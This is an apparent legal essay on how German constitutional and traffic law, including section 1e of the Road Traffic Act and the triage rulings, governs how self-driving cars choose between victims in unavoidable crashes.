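To minimise deaths, a car has to estimate how likely each person is to die, and age and sex help predict this. According to figures von Ungern-Sternberg quotes from the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, a female driver in a crash is 28 per cent more likely to die than a male driver of similar age, and a driver of 70 is three times as likely to die as one of 20.

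She thinks crash algorithms may use such figures. If the car ignored age and sex, it would underestimate the danger to women and older people, and they would be worse off. She also points out that constitutional, criminal and civil law all rank life above health and health above property. An algorithm must therefore give the highest priority to avoiding deaths and serious injuries, and it cannot do so without predicting them. She calls this use of age and sex a justified form of statistical discrimination, which means using a trait to predict something else.

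She acknowledges that the car will then often decide against men and the young. Suppose, as another illustration, that in each of 100 crashes the car must hit either a 20-year-old with a 20 per cent chance of dying or a 70-year-old with a 60 per cent chance. If it chose at random, about 10 of the younger people and 30 of the older ones would die. If it minimised deaths, it would always hit the younger person, and about 20 of the younger people and none of the older ones would die, which is half as many deaths overall but twice as many among the young. Most users of the Moral Machine wanted cars to spare the young instead.

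The ban on choosing by personal traits survives in principle even if the car uses age, because the car spares the older person for being more fragile, not for being worth more. A life insurer may likewise charge by age without valuing anyone less. If the car could measure fragility directly, it would not need to use age.

In practice the ban would apply to few crashes. Von Ungern-Sternberg herself says that crash algorithms work with probabilities, and the ban affects the choice only if both people are about equally likely to die. Otherwise the car chooses by the forecast, so even a modest difference in risk between two groups means that it always chooses against the same group. If the groups differ by age, the disadvantage evens out over a lifetime, since people bear the extra risk when young and benefit when old. A disadvantage based on sex doesn't even out, and the Basic Law expressly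 forbids it. The Ethics Commission, which she cites in support of the ban, also prohibited distinctions by "physical or mental constitution", which seems to cover fragility.

At the end of the article, she asks what should happen if a man's and a woman's risks of death differ by 10, 25 or 50 per cent. As a partial remedy, she proposes that the rules define corridors within which different risks count as equal. A corridor of 30 per cent would cover the difference Evans found between men and women, but not the much larger one between drivers aged 20 and 70.

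Relying on forecasts can also penalise people for being careful. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) gives the example of a car that has to hit one of two cyclists. If it only minimises damage, it will hit the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Von Ungern-Sternberg mentions helmets elsewhere in her article as an example of conduct for which a person may be responsible. On that criterion, the car would hit the cyclist without one. She doesn't say which consideration should prevail. The passage she quotes from Evans contains a harsher case. It says that a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one, so a car that relied on this figure would spare the drunk driver.

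### The triage decisions of 2021 and 2025

German law has since had to address similar forecasts in medicine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine complainants argued that the state had failed to protect disabled people in case hospitals ran out of intensive care. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) agreed that parliament had to act but left it leeway over how. According to the decision's headnotes, printed in *BVerfG verpflichtet Gesetzgeber zur Regelung der Triage* (2022), the Basic Law forbids direct and indirect discrimination because of disability and obliges the state to protect disabled people against it, including when private parties discriminate. A law journal's summary, *Benachteiligungsrisiken von Menschen mit Behinderung in der Triage* (2022), lists unconscious stereotyping and assumptions about other illnesses among the matters the decision covers.

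Parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress explains in *Germany* (2025) that doctors had to allocate treatment solely by the patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and could not consider disability, age or frailty. In an order published in November 2025, the Court declared the section void because the federal parliament had no power to regulate triage. It did not decide whether the criteria were constitutional, and the duty to protect disabled people remains.

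Neither decision settles whether a car may count victims. The 2021 decision does not rule out injury forecasts either, because a patient with a poor chance of survival may lose the bed, whereas a car would avoid the more fragile road user. But the Court's concern about stereotypes applies to any system that guesses a person's condition from appearance. Unlike a doctor, who can examine a patient, a car may have only a camera image and a table of averages.

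Although the statute is void, it shows which choices between patients parliament was willing to allow, and it supports von Ungern-Sternberg only in part. It let doctors rank patients by their chance of survival, which over many cases tends to save more lives. But it barred them from considering age, which she would let the car use. It also forbade them to take treatment away from one patient to give it to another. The first patient is in much the same position as the pedestrian on the pavement, since he will probably live unless someone intervenes to save another person.

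## What legislatures can prescribe and what Germany's 2021 Act says

Von Ungern-Sternberg argues at the end of her 2019 article that a statute would still be useful even if human dignity already forbids a car to choose by personal traits or to put its passengers first, because the constitution leaves too much open. It doesn't settle whether programmers commit a crime when a constitutionally permitted algorithm kills somebody. A company that programmed its cars to minimise deaths, as she would allow, could still face a prosecutor who agrees with Wörner that programmers cannot claim the switchman's excuse.

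She also expects manufacturers to favor their customers' safety over everyone else's, because the market rewards it. Lando Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, cites a Mercedes representative who said that the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety before that of pedestrians. Kirchmair wants the law to stop such plans, since outside an emergency no company or private person may decide who lives and dies.

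Her remaining reason is democratic. Rules for crashes distribute risks to life, so she thinks the legislature should set them itself. Even the seemingly simple principle of putting people before property involves choices on which societies differ, such as whether a car in India should avoid sacred cows. The legislature would also have to decide how the car selects between victims. She considers random selection, minimising deaths, and rules that depend on where people are and on what they have done.

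### Where the car may steer

No law has ever defined who bears the risk of being hit by a car that cannot stop. Such a definition would have been of little use because human drivers could hardly apply it in a fraction of a second, but a crash algorithm can. Von Ungern-Sternberg describes four possible definitions in her 2017 chapter. The widest places the risk on everyone within the car's reach, even on private land. A narrower one covers all road users, including pedestrians on the pavement and cyclists on cycle paths. Another covers only people on the roadway, and the narrowest covers only people in the car's lane.

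Each definition gives the car a different risk area, a space that it may not leave in a dilemma. In 2019 she compared this to a railway, whose rails limit the train's path. If the car had to keep to its lane, people on the pavement would know that no self-driving car would turn towards them to save others, and manufacturers could design for fewer possible crashes. She considers this predictability the best reason for a narrow risk area. Arguments about who benefits from cars are less conclusive. One could exempt pedestrians because motorists create the danger and enjoy the speed, but one could also say that everybody depends on road transport for goods and services.

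A lane rule favours neither passengers nor pedestrians as such. In the tunnel example, the car would hit the pedestrian in front of it. In another of her examples, a lorry has strayed into the car's lane and the car could escape only by killing someone at the roadside. Under the rule, the car would stay in its lane and the passenger would die. The car could still swerve onto a pavement that was certain to be empty, because nobody would then have to die.

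Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that such rules, like other traffic rules, merely regulate traffic and do not weigh lives. That is convincing for the narrow definitions of the danger zone. The wide ones are harder to defend, because a pedestrian on the pavement would survive if the car kept straight on, even if the law counts the pavement as part of the zone. She accepts that a legislature can't redefine risks at will. A society committed to the right to life, she writes, does not treat being killed for one's organs as one of life's ordinary risks. A legislature that wants cars to swerve therefore needs a reason beyond the definition itself for exposing the pedestrian.

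### Who caused the danger

The car could also be programmed to take account of fault. If it had to hit one of two pedestrians, it could hit the one who had crossed against a red light. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks this would encourage careful behaviour, and she notes that equality law is less strict about distinctions based on conduct than about those based on personal traits. She also argues from the 2006 ruling that if the state may kill hijackers because they are responsible for the danger, a crash algorithm may factor in responsibility too.

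The comparison with hijackers goes too far for an ordinary jaywalker. Hijackers mean to kill and can stop at any time. Someone who crosses on red has broken a minor rule, mostly at his own risk, and can do nothing once the car is about to hit him. Fault is easier to defend as a tie-breaker when one of two pedestrians has to die, because the careless one had a better chance of preventing that. It would be much harder to justify killing two careless people to save a careful one.

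She doubts that the rule would work well in practice. Often nobody can say who caused a crash until investigators have examined it. If the cause is a technical failure, none of the people at risk may be at fault, and the law does not hold young children responsible. Even when the fault is clear, the car may be unable to confine the harm to the person at fault. She gives the example of a bus that drifts into the oncoming lane because its driver has fallen asleep. A car that steered into the bus because the bus driver was to blame could kill the bus passengers, who had done nothing wrong, as well as the people in the car.

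### How much risk counts

Whatever rule a legislature chooses, the car can apply it only to probabilities. Von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether a 50 per cent risk of a severe injury, such as brain damage, is worse than a 10 per cent risk of death. In 100 crashes of this kind, the car could either leave about 50 people with brain damage or kill about 10. The principle that life ranks above health doesn't settle the question, because taken literally it would make the car accept any number of brain injuries to avoid the smallest risk of a death, and hardly anyone drives that way. She notes that medical law and police law also work with probabilities, but she proposes no figure.

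In 2017 she also thought that a car may risk slightly injuring someone to save a unique cultural site, provided that criminal law, tort law or human rights law would allow the same trade-off.

The legislature would also have to decide when two people count as equally endangered. She suggests corridors for this, and the legislature would have to set their width and specify whether it is measured in percentage points or as a relative difference. If one person has a 40 per cent risk of dying and another a 50 per cent risk, the difference is ten percentage points, but the second risk is a quarter higher than the first. With a limit of 30 per cent, the car would treat two people as equals if their risks differed by 29 per cent, but would always hit the less fragile one if they differed by 31. A forecast from a camera image is unlikely to be that precise.

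### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

In July 2021, two years after her article, Germany's Autonomous Driving Act added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), explains that these sections allow cars to drive without constant human supervision in areas that the authorities have approved. Section 1e(2) lists ten things that the car's equipment must be able to do. The rules on crashes are in the second item, which also requires the car to obey traffic law.

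The Act requires the car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must weigh them and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the Act forbids any "Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (weighting by personal traits).

The Act matches two of von Ungern-Sternberg's proposals. It puts life first, and it makes the ban on choosing victims by personal traits a condition of approval, which binds the manufacturers who write the code. The government's Ethics Commission had recommended both rules in 2017, and Kirchmair describes its report as the basis of the Act, so the match is no evidence that von Ungern-Sternberg influenced the Act.

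The Act is less clear on whether a car may use age and sex to forecast injuries, as von Ungern-Sternberg would allow. A court could accept her reasoning and hold that a car that spares an old man because he is fragile is not weighing lives by age. But the car would still use his age to decide whom to hit, and the Act's wording seems to forbid that.

Section 1e(2) doesn't mention the number of victims. The requirement to reduce harm suggests that fewer deaths are better, and being one of four people on the road is not a personal trait. A manufacturer could probably rely on this to minimise deaths, but nothing expressly requires it to. This fits von Ungern-Sternberg's view that the state may prescribe such a rule but need not. It fits less well with her wish for parliament to make the choice, because the text leaves much of it to the manufacturer. The same is true of fault, which section 1e(2)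 doesn't mention either.

The section contains no express rule on passengers, although von Ungern-Sternberg thinks dignity forbids preferring them. Sitting in the car isn't a personal trait either. The closest provision defines the safe state that a car must enter when it reaches the limits of its abilities. The car must stop in as safe a place as possible to ensure the greatest possible safety for its occupants, other road users and third parties. The definition ranks none of these groups above the others, but it concerns stopping and not the choice between victims.

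The Act also does not define risk areas of the kind she describes. The approved areas determine where a car may operate, not where it may steer in a crash. The duty to obey traffic law may have a similar effect to risk areas, since German traffic rules normally keep cars on the roadway. In 2017 von Ungern-Sternberg argued that self-driving cars should be able to depart from traffic rules if the law can justify it. Her example was a car that crosses a solid line to get round an obstacle without endangering anyone. An exception limited to manoeuvres that endanger no one would not allow a car to steer onto a pavement with a pedestrian on it.

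The Act also requires a human supervisor, who can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre from outside. But the car must not carry out an approved manoeuvre if it would endanger people. Parliament therefore did not address the worry about "death by algorithm" by letting a human order the car to sacrifice somebody.

The Act leaves a gap for less automated cars. Section 1e covers level 4 on the engineers' scale of automation from 0 to 5, where nobody in the car needs to watch the road. A level 3 car also drives itself, but it can ask its driver to take over, usually with a few seconds' warning. Parliament allowed such cars in 2017, and the research service lists no rule on dilemma situations among the requirements for them. A level 3 car could face such a situation before its driver reacts. If its manufacturer programmed it to choose by personal traits, a legal objection would have to rely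 on von Ungern-Sternberg's argument that dignity binds private companies even without a statute.

Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act again in 2026. The Bundestag, its lower house, passed the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) on 26 March, and the Bundesrat (2026), which represents the federal states, approved it on 8 May. The only change to automated driving that the research service mentions is simpler terminology for level 3 cars, but the Bundestag's late changes to the bill also altered the rules for testing. The service's paper, completed on 28 May, still lists the rules on crashes. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), a bill from August, would change how vehicle owners check driving licences but would not amend section 1e.

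### Kirchmair and Rostalski on the Act

Kirchmair thinks Germany regulated too little. He argues from the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 forbids the state to kill intentionally and obliges it to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers it knows of or ought to know of. A state need not ban road traffic but must regulate it, for example by limiting drivers' blood alcohol. Kirchmair infers that if self-driving cars make the roads much safer, the state must allow them. These cars also make it possible to decide the course of a crash in advance, and he thinks the duty to protect life requires the law to govern that decision.

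So far he largely agrees with von Ungern-Sternberg, but he goes further on numbers. He thinks Article 2 gives an important role to minimising harm, "potentially even to the extent that human lives have to be offset", whereas she leaves states free to decide against counting lives. Like her, he objects that a state which declines to intervene also lets people die. He thinks hijacked aircraft are too different from cars to help much. He concludes that the Act contains some important elements but cannot be a model for Europe or the United States, because it falls too far short of regulating dilemmas comprehensively.

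Article 2 gives stronger support to Kirchmair's claim that rules must exist than to any particular rule. The state can choose how to meet a duty to take reasonable precautions, and the pedestrian on the pavement can invoke that duty too. Kirchmair also warns against taking answers from debates that had other purposes. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can no longer stop and will kill somebody whether he steers left, right or straight ahead. Kohler asked whether a court could punish the driver. Deciding whether one driver is guilty does not settle what a legislature should prescribe for every car.

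The criminal lawyer Frauke Rostalski criticises the Act for the opposite reason, objecting that it allows a car to turn towards uninvolved people and allows programmers to count lives. Her criticism depends on reading the Act's silence as permission. If counting lives violates dignity, the constitution forbids it even if the Act does not, and a court could interpret section 1e(2) accordingly. But the court could do so only once a case reached it, possibly after a death. The Ethics Commission's ninth rule, which protects uninvolved people, shows that parliament could have dealt with the matter in a sentence, but parliament would then have had to decide the question on which the Commission's members had failed to agree.

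### Whether such crashes are too rare to regulate

One objection is that legislatures should ignore such dilemmas. Kirchmair cites Heather Roff's essay *The folly of trolleys* (2018) for the complaint that they are too fictitious to be useful for regulation. Von Ungern-Sternberg concedes that the switchman case looks like an academic exercise and that engineers mostly work on less spectacular questions, such as a car's speed and its position in the lane. She replies that accidents will continue as long as people make mistakes and vehicles or roads fail, and that engineers are already designing software to control how a car behaves in an accident.

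Kirchmair adds that with millions of cars on the road, even the most extraordinary situation is likely to occur somewhere. He cites figures showing that about 22,000 people died on EU roads in 2021. If, for illustration, self-driving cars cut this by 90 per cent and only one in a hundred of the remaining deaths involved a choice between victims, software would still make that choice about 22 times a year. Nobody knows the true share, and it could be much smaller.

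He also argues that the underlying problem is common, because every risky manoeuvre requires a decision about what probability of a collision to accept. He is right, but this is partly a different subject, since a rule for unavoidable crashes doesn't settle how much room a car should leave when it overtakes a cyclist. That decision may affect far more people than the rule does.

German roads have provided little evidence so far. According to the research service, neither level 3 nor level 4 cars were in use in significant numbers by May 2026. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for level 3 systems but announced early that year that they would stop offering them, because the systems were expensive and few customers wanted them. Many cities were testing level 4 vehicles in public transport, and some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis during 2026. According to the studies and companies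 the service consulted, the biggest obstacle was the lack of common international rules and standards.

If dilemma situations turn out to be very rare, their rarity is a reason to prefer a simple rule over a complicated one. A car that brakes and stays in its lane doesn't need to forecast injuries or know anyone's age, and other people can predict what it will do. Compared with counting victims, this rule leads to more deaths only in crashes where swerving would have killed fewer people, so the rarer those crashes are, the fewer additional people die because the car behaves predictably.
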